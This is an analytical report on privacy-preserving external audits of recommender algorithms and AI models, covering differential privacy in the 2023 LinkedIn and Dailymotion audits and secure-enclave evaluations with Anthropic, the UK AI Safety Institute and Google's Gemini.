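A researcher could reduce the noise by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. For the count of 20, the average of 100 answers would typically be within one or two of the truth. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the losses. If each of k queries has a loss of ε, the total is at most kε, according to *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025). For the 100 repetitions, that limit is 10, a hundred times the loss from asking once.

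A total privacy budget of 1 therefore allows ten counts at 0.1 each, after which the data owner stops answering. The researcher could instead ask for 100 counts at 0.01 each, but the noise in each would then have a scale of 100. Because every query uses up part of the budget, the researcher can't freely look at the data in dozens of ways before choosing an analysis, as a statistician with a copy of it could.

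### Protecting a row and protecting a person

The example assumed one row per person. LinkedIn's table had one row per session, and that makes a large difference to the protection.

If the software protects each row separately, a count still has a sensitivity of 1, and an epsilon of 0.1 still needs noise with a scale of only 10. But a user who opened LinkedIn 100 times appears in 100 rows, and removing that user could change the count by 100. The effective epsilon for the whole person is therefore 10, which means that the user's presence could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The published count could reveal that the user is in the data even though the software protected every row as promised.

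To protect the user at the original level, the software has to treat all 100 rows as one unit. This raises the sensitivity to 100 and the noise scale to 1,000. Errors of up to 3,000 would then be common, so a count of 40,000 could be wrong by 7.5%, and a count of 2,000 would be almost meaningless. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives the general rule that the noise depends on the largest number of items any single user contributes, so one extremely active user can make the results much less accurate for everyone.

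Data owners usually deal with this by limiting how many rows they keep for each user. *Click Without Compromise* (2024) describes the common practice of keeping only a user's first k records. With a limit of 10 sessions, the scale in the example falls from 1,000 to 100. However, the most active users lose most of their rows, so the result describes occasional visitors better than it describes the people who see the most recommendations. In a study of how an algorithm affects heavy users, this could remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

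LinkedIn had already dealt with this problem in marketing analytics. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API: A Privacy Preserving Data Analytics System at Scale* describes a system that protects whole users and has a separate service to enforce a strict privacy budget. In their accounts of the 2023 audit, OpenDP, OpenMined and Wagh and colleagues do not state whether LinkedIn protected rows or users, and they give no value for epsilon. Without those two facts, readers cannot tell whether the differential privacy guarantee was very strong or only nominal. The US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees in 2025, partly because a lack of common standards makes vendors' claims hard to judge.

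### What each platform required

Sources disagree about whether the Dailymotion audit used differential privacy. *OpenMined* describes queries to both platforms as differentially private, with a privacy budget that the data owner set and PySyft enforced automatically, and lists differential privacy for every result as a design requirement. Wagh and colleagues contrast LinkedIn's requirement with Dailymotion, which "opted for policy-based access control with manual approval for each query", but a few lines later they attribute the Dailymotion inequality figures to a "differentially private Gini coefficient computation".

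The contrast Wagh and colleagues draw is probably right. It is specific, the people who wrote the technical report put their names to it, and OpenDP's own account mentions the requirement only for LinkedIn. The researchers may still have chosen to add noise to some Dailymotion results, perhaps because they reused code from the LinkedIn study. That would have given Dailymotion's users some extra protection.

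The accounts of LinkedIn's privacy budget also differ. According to OpenDP, the researchers wrote the differentially private queries and LinkedIn's data managers set the budget, while Wagh and colleagues write that the software automatically applied a budget to each request. Both could be true if the researchers' code added the noise and the server checked the privacy loss. *OpenMined* also mentions that the software offered both an automatic way of applying differential privacy and a manual one for organisations new to it. For users, it matters more whether anyone limited the total privacy loss, because a cap on each request doesn't limit the total if a researcher can keep sending requests. None of these sources gives the number of queries or the total loss.

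Dailymotion's choice carried little privacy risk if its table mostly described videos, as Beers and Toner's account implies, because a statistic about suggestiveness scores would then expose little about any viewer. However, *OpenMined* states that the researchers' queries drew on logs of user interactions containing personal information, and it does not distinguish between the two platforms. Manual review works well for a handful of queries from four known people, but it would work less well for hundreds of queries from strangers, who might combine the answers.

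### What slowed the researchers down

Wagh and colleagues doubt that the LinkedIn study could have run without mock data, but the mock data also misled the researchers. The mock table was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while LinkedIn's real data had long tails and many extreme values. Code that worked on the mock table ran into unforeseen problems on the real one, and the researchers had to make a series of further requests to learn about the data.

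Under differential privacy, this kind of mismatch can make results less accurate and use up the privacy budget. To add up a column of numbers, the software needs an upper limit on each value, because the sensitivity of a sum depends on the gap between the largest and smallest values allowed. Suppose the mock table suggests that no post has more than 50 reactions, and the researcher sets the limit there. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise has a scale of 500. If some real posts have 50,000 reactions, keeping the limit means the software counts each of them as 50, and the total is far too low. Raising the limit to 50,000 increases the noise scale to 500,000. Finding a sensible limit in between takes more queries, and each one uses up some of the budget.

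LinkedIn could have avoided part of this by making a mock table with realistic tails. But the more closely a mock table imitates the real data, the more it reveals about them. Wagh and colleagues mention that a mock table may even include a few real records, which would need their own protection.

The researchers reduced the problem by dividing the work. According to *OpenMined*, the first researcher gathered descriptive statistics from both platforms for the others to build on. This saves privacy budget because several people can use the same published figure without requesting it again.

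The companies also needed a lot of support. *OpenMined* warns that PySyft was "not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's assistance", and Trask told the senators that "minimally viable versions" of the technology still had to become robust. A platform that joined in 2023 therefore got a team of specialists along with the free software. No published account gives the hours that OpenMined, LinkedIn or Dailymotion spent, so the trial is weak evidence that the method reduces the cost of outside access.

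In a response to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, OpenMined cited its experience with LinkedIn and Reddit and argued that its tools could shorten a process from months to hours or days. That may describe the time from submitting a query to receiving an answer. It can hardly include the time needed to persuade a company, prepare its data and install a server, since the first phase took more than a year for two platforms.

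The legal side seems to have gone more smoothly. Beers and Toner report that the researchers and Dailymotion did not need an extensive legal review, because nobody outside the company would see the data. OpenMined adds that the arrangement removed legal liability from the researchers. This is an advantage over schemes in which researchers take custody of personal data and are responsible for any leak. However, the project was voluntary and everyone was on good terms, and no court has had to decide who would be responsible if an approved answer exposed somebody.

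The researchers had to trust the platforms. OpenMined acknowledged to Ofcom that in such a set-up the outsider relies on the company to move the code from the mock server to the real one and run it unchanged. Because noise is added to protect privacy, a researcher who receives a slightly odd number also cannot easily tell whether it results from the noise, a mistake in the code or interference by the company.

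### Did the trial remove the barriers?

OpenMined concludes from the project that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Beers and Toner make the more cautious claim that companies can no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

The trial gives the bold version some support on privacy. Two companies let outsiders compute statistics on about 80 million records without giving them the raw data. LinkedIn agreed to this for data about its users' sessions, which its lawyers would presumably have been reluctant to hand over. But the protection depends on the question being asked. Trask concedes in a footnote that differential privacy works poorly on platforms with very few users. The same problem arises on large platforms when a researcher studies a small group, as the count of 20 showed.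 Even with PySyft, a company has a legitimate privacy reason to refuse to release an exact count of a tiny group of users.

The evidence for the system's security is mostly the absence of known failures. The researchers were cooperative, and Wagh and colleagues describe no attempt to attack the system or to smuggle data out through an approved query. A company considering opening its servers to less familiar researchers would want such tests first. It could also cite OpenMined's own warning that the software was not ready for private data without help.

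The claim is weakest for intellectual property. The Dailymotion audit revealed that one algorithm handled 77% of the traffic and that two others excluded videos with a score of 0.5 or more. These facts describe how the company runs its business, and they became public because Dailymotion was willing to release them. Another company might reasonably regard such facts as trade secrets, and remote execution does not hide an approved answer.

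According to Trask's Senate statement, a company previously had to ask whether it trusted a researcher with everything the researcher might see, but with these tools it can ask whether a specific question should be answered. The trial supports this for questions about averages and proportions in a large log. This removes one common argument for refusing all access, though companies can still object to particular questions, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for self-serving ones. The 2023 audits cannot show how an unwilling company would handle such a dispute, since both platforms had volunteered.

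### Radicalisation, the original question

New Zealand's government told the IGF in 2023 that the Christchurch Call wanted to understand "the risk of radicalisation to violence" and whether attempts to draw people away from extremism work. According to a project summary published by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the initiative still "specifically aims to better understand the role of algorithms in radicalization". The questions the researchers are known to have studied in 2023 concerned industries, job advertisements, suggestive videos and the concentration of recommendations.

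The suggestiveness score came closest to the original subject because it covered violence. But it combined violence with sexual content, and violent videos are not necessarily extremist. News footage of a war might score high, while a calm lecture by a terrorist recruiter might score close to zero. The finding that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos therefore does not show that the same was true of terrorist material.

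The founders had not promised an answer in the first phase. Their launch statement conceded that the initiative "won't tell us all we need to know" about the outcomes that algorithms drive, according to Newshub's *Christchurch Call* (2022). The first phase was meant to build and test software, and it succeeded at that. Experts of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had hoped for more. Their report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, treated the initiative as a pilot of the kind of study they had been advocating, on how recommender systems affect users' exposure to extremist content. The 2023 audits showed that outsiders could run such a study on a willing platform, but nobody went on to run one.

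OpenMined's summary lists the technical report's goals for future work, which are to include more platforms, follow content as it spreads between them, and use other data to measure real-world effects. Each would bring the work closer to studying radicalisation. Each would also require more from companies than LinkedIn and Dailymotion gave, since researchers would have to follow the same people for months and know what they watched elsewhere.

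Differential privacy would make that study even harder. Platforms remove terrorist videos when they find them, so few people are likely to watch many of them on any one service. A researcher studying how an algorithm led those people to the videos would be working with counts closer to 20 than to 40,000, and would need many sessions from each person. The noise added for differential privacy distorts results most when groups are small and each person appears many times.

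## The 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

The UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce announced a partnership with OpenMined on 30 October 2023, twelve days before the first phase of the Christchurch Call initiative ended. The Taskforce, then 18 weeks old, was hiring researchers to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), OpenMined would "develop and deploy technical infrastructure" for safety research across governments and AI research organisations. The department also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter ethics team that worked with OpenMined, would help develop the Taskforce's safety infrastructure. Neither the government's announcement nor OpenMined's gave a budget or timetable.

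The government was already turning the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could run tests involving national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. It listed "secure methods to prompt or fine-tune systems with sensitive data" among the tools the institute might build. Several large AI companies had promised in June 2023 to give the government early access to their models.

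The partnership led to a trial with Anthropic, which Trask and colleagues described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* in November 2024. Of the 33 authors, 28 worked at OpenMined, four at Anthropic and one at the institute.

### Two secrets instead of one

Dailymotion could run the researchers' code on its own server and read every line, because the researchers had nothing to hide from the company. In a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons, both sides have something to hide. The developer could read the questions if the test ran on its server, and the institute could copy the model's weights if the test ran on the institute's server. The test therefore has to run somewhere neither side can see inside, and each side needs a veto over what happens there.

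Differential privacy, which LinkedIn required, does not solve this problem. According to *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who led work on OpenMined's PyGrid platform, the software now has to keep the inputs hidden and confirm that the agreed model and dataset went into the computation.

One way to do this, described in *TRUCE* (2024), is to give the model and the benchmark to a third party that both sides trust, which runs the test with both in readable form. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. Few organisations could hold both a government's weapons questions and a company's most valuable model. *TRUCE* also proposes a secure enclave, which even the organisation hosting it cannot access. OpenMined, Anthropic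 and the institute took this approach, and Trask and colleagues believe theirs was the first practical test of an NVIDIA H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

### The set-up

Anthropic and the institute each ran a Datasite on their own Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that software manages as a single system. The clusters could be small, with two worker machines, eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, because they only stored assets and handled requests. Each organisation loaded its asset and a mock version of it.

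The evaluation ran in a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP technology protected the container's memory, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor ran the model. According to NVIDIA, the H100 was the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection. AMD's hardware stops the graphics processor from reading the protected memory directly, so NVIDIA's driver encrypts data and passes it through a shared area of memory. The H100 does not encrypt data in its own memory. NVIDIA considers that memory, which is in the same package as the chip, safe from everyday physical attack tools.

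Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services that checked the enclave's software and hardware. Microsoft also supplied the cloud, so the participants depended on it more than the design requires. Trask and colleagues stress that the design does not require anyone to trust the cloud provider. NVIDIA also lets users verify its hardware locally, though it warns that a local copy of the revocation records may be out of date.

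Finally, OpenMined had to connect the two Datasites and the enclave. One party would start the exchange, and both then had to approve it and change their firewall rules to let in the other's traffic.

### From mock assets to shutdown

First, a researcher inspected the mock model and mock dataset. The software let a researcher from either organisation propose a test. In practice, according to Beers and Toner, the institute supplied the evaluation code and Anthropic supplied the model.

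The researcher next wrote the evaluation in Python, tried it on the mocks and submitted it. The code could use any outside software packages. In this test it did only inference, feeding inputs to a model and collecting its outputs. The researcher also had to submit policies covering the code's inputs, outputs and execution. For a test like this, an input policy might name the model and dataset the code could use, an output policy might name who would receive the answers, and a runtime policy might allow the code to run only once. Trask and colleagues do not reproduce the policies they used.

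Staff at both organisations then reviewed the code and policies independently. They could also check the enclave's attestation themselves and see every action taken in the project in a shared log. The enclave would run the code only after both sides had approved and signed it. Anthropic could therefore look for instructions that would copy out the weights, and the institute could look for any that would pass its questions to Anthropic.

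Anthropic read the evaluation code, so the test kept the institute's dataset secret but not its method. For example, if the code marks a reply as dangerous when it contains any of 40 technical terms, the company can work out from those terms what the test is about without seeing the questions. An evaluator could avoid this by moving the list into the hidden dataset, but the company would then be approving code whose behaviour depended on something it could not read. Beers and Toner reported in 2025 that OpenMined was developing ways to keep the researcher's code private as well.

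Once both sides had approved, the researcher started the run. The software assigned the enclave to the project, transferred the model and dataset over encrypted connections and ran the evaluation. As the parties had agreed, only the researcher who had proposed the test received the results. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

Anthropic and the institute used public material in place of the assets they would want to protect in a real evaluation. Anthropic's model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. The institute's test consisted of five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers.

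This was a sensible choice for a first attempt, because a mistake would have done no harm. But the test therefore did not show that either organisation would trust the system with anything valuable. Neither organisation had to decide whether to send sensitive material to a rented machine, such as the weights of a Claude model in Anthropic's case or a sensitive question in the institute's. OpenMined acknowledged in 2026 that the trial had given useful feedback but had not achieved the central aim of having two organisations protect their actual confidential assets.

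The evaluation was also too small to measure a model's ability. If a model answered three of five questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Trask and colleagues published no score.

Beers and Toner conclude from the exercise that governments and AI companies can agree on how to test frontier models and can enforce those agreements. Two such organisations did agree on a computation and run it under joint control. But they used GPT-2, which was five years old and far from the frontier, and the negotiation was easy because neither side had anything to lose. A company would probably argue much harder over code that would run on its best model.

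### Twenty-eight minutes on one call

Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone involved on the same call. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time, about 4%, waiting for the software to move the assets into the enclave, run the code and return the results. They spent the rest reaching an agreement.

Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues' figure of 71 seconds is technically consistent with this, but it is more useful because it is exact, includes the transfer, and comes from people who took part.

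Trask and colleagues treat the result as a baseline for procedure rather than computing speed, and call on future researchers to find ways to avoid the "30 minute governance process". Their measurement is right, but the computer's share of the time was only 4% mostly because it had so little to do. If the same people had spent 27 minutes approving a ten-hour evaluation, the discussion would have taken about 4% of the total time.

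For this reason, the timing is poor evidence that legal agreements and code review have replaced the computing overhead of enclaves as the main bottleneck. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 trial to support this broader claim. The claim may well be true, but a test with five rows of data could hardly have revealed a computing bottleneck.

The 27 minutes may also be a poor guide to how long people would need for a real evaluation. The participants appear to have started the clock after installing the software and connecting the three sites. They were all available at once, and most of them knew the software well. Even the institute's one author, Ishan Mishra, is listed as an author of OpenMined's 2023 auditing guide. A company reviewing code for its most valuable model would probably involve security staff and lawyers, who might take days. But two organisations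 that had already approved one evaluation could approve a similar one much faster, especially if only the hidden questions changed.

### Speed at scale

The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 3 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100 processor. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes in the same format, or at least 25 H100s. Those processors would constantly exchange data over links that also need protection. The 2024 test involved nothing like this, and Trask and colleagues say work remains on scheduling large jobs across clusters of enclaves, tracking their progress and agreeing who pays for them.

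Trask and colleagues write that enclaves on graphics processors slow computation by less than 5%, but they did not measure this in their test. Their reference for the figure has the wrong title and authors, but it links to *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark written mostly by staff of Phala Network, which offers confidential computing. *Double Blind Evals* attributes the same figure to NVIDIA's 2023 post about the H100. In that post, NVIDIA explains that the slowdown should be small when a processor does a lot of computing for each piece of data it receives, but gives no overall percentage.

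Zhu and colleagues used the same combination of AMD and NVIDIA hardware as the 2024 test and found an overhead below 5% for most typical queries. The overhead was largest for their smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters and generated text 6.9% more slowly. GPT-2 is even smaller, so its overhead may have been above 5%. This would have made no practical difference, since removing a 5% slowdown from a 71-second wait saves less than four seconds.

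Later benchmarks show how much the overhead can vary. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on an H100 with Intel's equivalent of AMD's technology. These percentages are relative to the slower, protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which is the usual measure, the losses were about 15% and 17%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers a newer generation of processors.

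| Benchmark | Hardware | Reduction in output speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | NVIDIA H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 6.9% with 8 billion parameters, 4.6% with 14 billion, about zero with 70 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA H100, Intel TDX | About 15% with 7 billion parameters, about 17% with 30 billion |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | NVIDIA B200, Intel TDX | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software settings |

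The first two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether larger models lose more or less performance. They are hard to compare directly because the two teams used different processors and models, and Zhu and colleagues measured one request at a time while Wang and colleagues sent several every second. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for similar single-processor systems and then testing the actual workload.

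Even the higher figures would rarely justify refusing an evaluation. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about twelve at Wang and colleagues' slower speeds. It is less clear how a model spread across many processors would perform. In the Blackwell benchmark, encrypted traffic between processors is a separate source of delay, which grows with the share of time the processors spend communicating.

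### What the participants found difficult

The firewall changes were a small task in this test, but they could become a serious obstacle when real assets are involved. A company that guards its weights has good reason to be wary of any new route into its network, even one that accepts traffic only from one named partner. OpenMined's list of practical problems from its pilots begins with how to run such projects without opening new holes in a firewall. It also includes organisations with conflicting trust requirements, and partners who update the software at different times but still need to work together.

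Participants also complained that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. Attestation produces fingerprints, certificates and version numbers for several layers of software, and few of the people who have to approve an evaluation can interpret them. On the call, participants said they wanted a simple sign that they could trust a result from an enclave, like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure connection, which lets people use an online bank without inspecting its certificate.

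The designer's case study supports the idea that interpretation is a large part of the problem. Between 2021 and 2023 the designer interviewed policy advisers, academics, and staff at campaign groups and AI companies, and found that most difficulties were organisational rather than computational. The designer then prototyped a page where each party could vote on a proposed computation, with a chat window beside it, and a simplified view for people without technical training. According to the case study, these ideas later informed the 2024 test. The case study does not give the number of interviews, and the designer had an interest in showing that better interfaces were needed, but the findings fit what the participants reported.

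A lock icon would be harder to build for evaluations than for websites. The browser's lock shows that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls the address it claims, but not that the site is honest. Similarly, an icon for enclaves could confirm that the approved code ran on genuine hardware, but someone would still have to read the code and judge whether it was safe and tested anything worthwhile. The icon could shorten the part of the 27 minutes that people spent checking the machine, though Trask and colleagues do not report how long that part was. In 2026 they still described the lock icon as an eventual goal.

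The outside researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. This did no harm because the architecture was already public, but for a commercial model it would be a serious leak. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They name the architecture's visibility as one of the test's two main limitations. The other is that the test covered only benchmarking, while some evaluators also want to examine a model's internal workings.

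Trask and colleagues had already raised the problem of architecture and were working on a remedy called deferred execution. In this approach, the researcher's code describes the operations, and the system holding the model runs them later, so the researcher does not need to see the whole model.

They also warned that larger clusters could leak information through timing. Encryption hides the contents of messages between processors, but an observer may still see their timing and size. A regular pattern of exchanges might suggest how many layers a model has or how its owner has divided it between machines. NVIDIA switches off the H100's performance counters in its protected mode to prevent one such leak, but this doesn't hide the traffic between machines. Beers and Toner wrote that scaling up would take significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been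 addressed". This is hard to reconcile with Trask and colleagues, who said that timing leaks in clusters "must be researched".

### Trust, usability and approvals

Trask and colleagues set three criteria for judging the trial, but published measurements for only one of them.

| Criterion | What they published |
|---|---|
| Perceived trust in the security of the model and data | No ratings or survey, only the request for a simpler way to verify results |
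| Usability, especially the time and people needed to coordinate an evaluation | The 28-minute timing and comments from participants |
| Time each organisation needed to obtain internal approval for the pilot | Nothing |

The usability data come from a single session, so they can't show how much the time varies or whether people get faster with practice. Trask and colleagues also do not give the number of people on the call. Half an hour uses two hours of staff time with four people and ten hours with 20.

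The lack of data on trust is understandable, since staff who handled only public files had little reason to worry about a leak. OpenMined could have asked them whether they would use the same system for a confidential model or dataset, and what would change their minds.

The missing approval times matter more, because internal approval may well take longer than everything else. Nearly thirteen months passed between the announcement of the Taskforce partnership and the publication of the results. Some of that time must have been spent building software, and some persuading lawyers and security teams to allow the test, which used a public model and five rows of public data. No participant has published how the time was divided.

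## The 2026 evaluations of Google's Gemini with hidden prompts and weights

The 2024 test used a public model and public questions. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that two outside evaluators had tested a model whose weights Google keeps secret, using questions meant to stay hidden from Google. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe as proprietary and "frontier class" in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI tested it first, with unused prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tried to make it produce harmful content with prompts written for Singapore's context.

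### Who supplied what

Google supplied the model, the software that runs it and a machine in its own cloud. OpenMined supplied PySyft, which handled both sides' code and approvals. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, a nonprofit that produces industry benchmarks. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the participants' technical report, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. Trask and 29 colleagues wrote the report. Half of the 30 list Google as an affiliation, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined.

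Singapore's AI safety institute is the country's Digital Trust Centre, working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, according to the institute's website. Its evaluation is much less well documented than AVERI's. Trask and colleagues give the subject of the prompts but not their number, their languages or who graded the replies, and they describe the set-up only for AVERI's test.

That test ran on one virtual machine in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for running software in enclaves. Intel's TDX technology, the counterpart of the AMD technology used in 2024, encrypted the main memory. A single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory ran the model. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where its model server communicated through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. AVERI could therefore send prompts and receive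 replies much like an API customer, except that the readable text was supposed to stay inside the enclave until AVERI collected it. Trask and colleagues do not describe any examination of the model's internal workings.

### Why the prompts had to stay secret

Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and "zero-logging protocols" had long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. Neither they nor Trask and colleagues report a leak at Google. But evaluators have to take a company's word that such measures work, and a prompt can leak by accident if it is logged and the log ends up in a later training set.

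Trask and colleagues cite three studies to show that the public has reason to doubt benchmark scores. They cite Xu and colleagues for the finding that roughly half of 31 models showed leakage. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a MINT Research newsletter that checked the references, found that the study's abstract concerns mathematical reasoning and does not give that fraction, so the figure may be Trask and colleagues' own reading of the results. A January 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination inflates scores more as it increases and as models get larger.

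The remaining study is about selective reporting, which hidden prompts would not prevent. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and, according to Trask and colleagues, published the top scorer. If a company submitted 27 equally good variants to a secret test, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The evaluator would have to limit attempts or publish all the scores.

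AILuminate was designed to stay useful longer than most benchmarks. Its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that half are public, for practice, and half are private, for the official test. An April 2026 post from MLCommons cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that scored 26 benchmarks for longevity. The median score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75.

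Even the private half is not fully hidden from developers. Thousands of requests for dangerous material would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons gets providers' permission to submit its prompts through what it calls whitelisted channels, and the provider receives them in readable form. AVERI instead used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their writers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that run the benchmark.

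If the enclave worked as intended, these prompts are still secret and can be reused. AVERI could test Google's next model on them and attribute a change in the score to the model rather than to Google having trained on the test. Testing through an API risks exposing the prompts every time, and writing replacements of the same difficulty takes time and money.

Hiding the prompts prevents Google from seeing what an outsider asks its model to do. If the model had given AVERI working instructions for a weapon, Google's abuse monitoring would not have detected them. Google could accept this risk with a small model and an evaluator it knew. A developer would have more reason to hesitate with its most capable model, particularly if it had switched off the safeguards for the test.

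NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, uses another way to keep a test secret. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps in a sequestered environment. This protects the data well, but a developer that guards its weights would have to trust NIST's environment.

The developer could also run its model directly on encrypted prompts, without being able to read them. This would remove the need to trust an enclave, but it is still very slow. The company Belfort reports a speed of two tokens (word fragments) a second for a model with 8 billion parameters (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). At that rate, 1,000 replies of 300 tokens each would take about 42 hours. An evaluator might tolerate this for a small model, but a Gemini-sized model would take far longer.

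### Hiding code as well as data

An enclave by itself protects a customer from a cloud provider. Trask and colleagues divide this protection into privacy, meaning the provider cannot read the customer's data, and veracity, meaning the provider cannot secretly run a different program and return a false result. A double-blind evaluation needs both protections between two customers who share a machine.

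In the puzzle of the two millionaires, only the numbers are secret, so both millionaires can read the program and get this protection by checking that the enclave is running it.

In an AI evaluation, the programs may be secret too, because the developer's code for running the model can reveal how it built the model, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But neither side can safely approve a program it has not read. Google's code might copy the prompts to a Google server, and AVERI's code might copy out the weights. The millionaires' solution therefore does not work here.

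Trask and colleagues propose to fix this problem by breaking the hidden code into small pieces. A modern AI model consists largely of calls to functions in open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. For example, one function adds two arrays of numbers and another multiplies them. These functions are public, but how the developer combines them is secret. Most of the functions also cannot contact another computer.

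The developer can black out sensitive passages of its code as long as they call only functions on an approved list. Suppose Google's code has 500 lines and Google hides 40 of them. AVERI reads the other 460. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only addition, multiplication and other local operations, and the enclave attests to the result. AVERI still does not know what the 40 lines calculate, but it knows that they cannot open a network connection or write to a file that something else sends out. An evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

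This is a clever idea, but the reviewer also has to track where a hidden passage's output goes. If a visible line sends that output to an error log, the hidden passage could put a prompt in the log using only permitted arithmetic. AVERI would have to treat everything the 40 lines return as if it contained the prompts, and check that none of it leaves the enclave except in AVERI's own results.

The developer has a harder problem, because the evaluator is supposed to receive results. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allowlist should exclude functions that leak intellectual property. But even addition can leak it, since adding zero to a model weight returns the weight. A hidden scoring program could return thousands of weights as "scores". Google would need to limit the size and form of the results as well as the functions that produce them. Allowing only a single percentage instead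 of a long list of decimals, for example, would leave almost no room to smuggle out weights.

### Fingerprints that mean something

All of this relies on both parties knowing what software the enclave is running, including the firmware, the operating system, the program that starts the containers and the evaluation software. A flaw in any of these could expose everything. Ordinary versions are often unsuitable because an administrator could log in to a normal server after the check and change its code. The enclave's operating system therefore needs remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and the applications must not be able to send messages freely.

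The first of Trask and colleagues' three safeguards is measurement, the chain of fingerprints that the processor signs. A matching fingerprint shows that the software is identical to another copy, but an evaluator also needs to know which source code the software came from.

Reproducible builds provide that link. A build process turns source code into the program that a computer runs. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for instance because the process inserts the time of day, and even a small difference changes the fingerprint completely. A reproducible build removes such variations, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical program. AVERI could then build the software itself, or ask an expert to do it, and compare the fingerprint with the enclave's. A single honest person could expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

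As a last safeguard, each party checks before releasing any data that the signature traces back to the chip maker, the report is fresh and every fingerprint matches. Trask and colleagues stress that nobody should have to rely on another participant's verdict or on a central service. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a useful addition for commercial AI services, which is to keep the signed reports in public logs so that an auditor can later check what ran on a particular day.

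Users cannot rebuild the chip maker's firmware, because it is closed-source. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because everyone who uses the chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot plant a special version to attack one customer. The processor also ties the firmware's version to its signing key, which lets a verifier refuse outdated versions.

### The seven-step procedure

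With these pieces in place, the procedure Trask and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft installed. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
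3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on. They can skip this if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real asset and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each party reads the other's redacted code, together with the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts call only approved functions, and decides whether to approve it.
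7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The diagram for this procedure shows the evaluator receiving aggregate figures. In practice, AVERI received the replies themselves, since its staff could not have graded them otherwise.

### What AVERI could not check

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of the design in three ways. Google's software for running Gemini includes functions that are not in any open-source library. Replacing them was "too significant of an engineering challenge for this project", so they stayed in. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the allowlist could not cover all of it.

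The second shortfall is that AVERI could not confirm for itself that the operating system running in the enclave came from its public source code. Google publishes the fingerprints to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys as an input, so an outsider without the keys cannot produce an identical copy.

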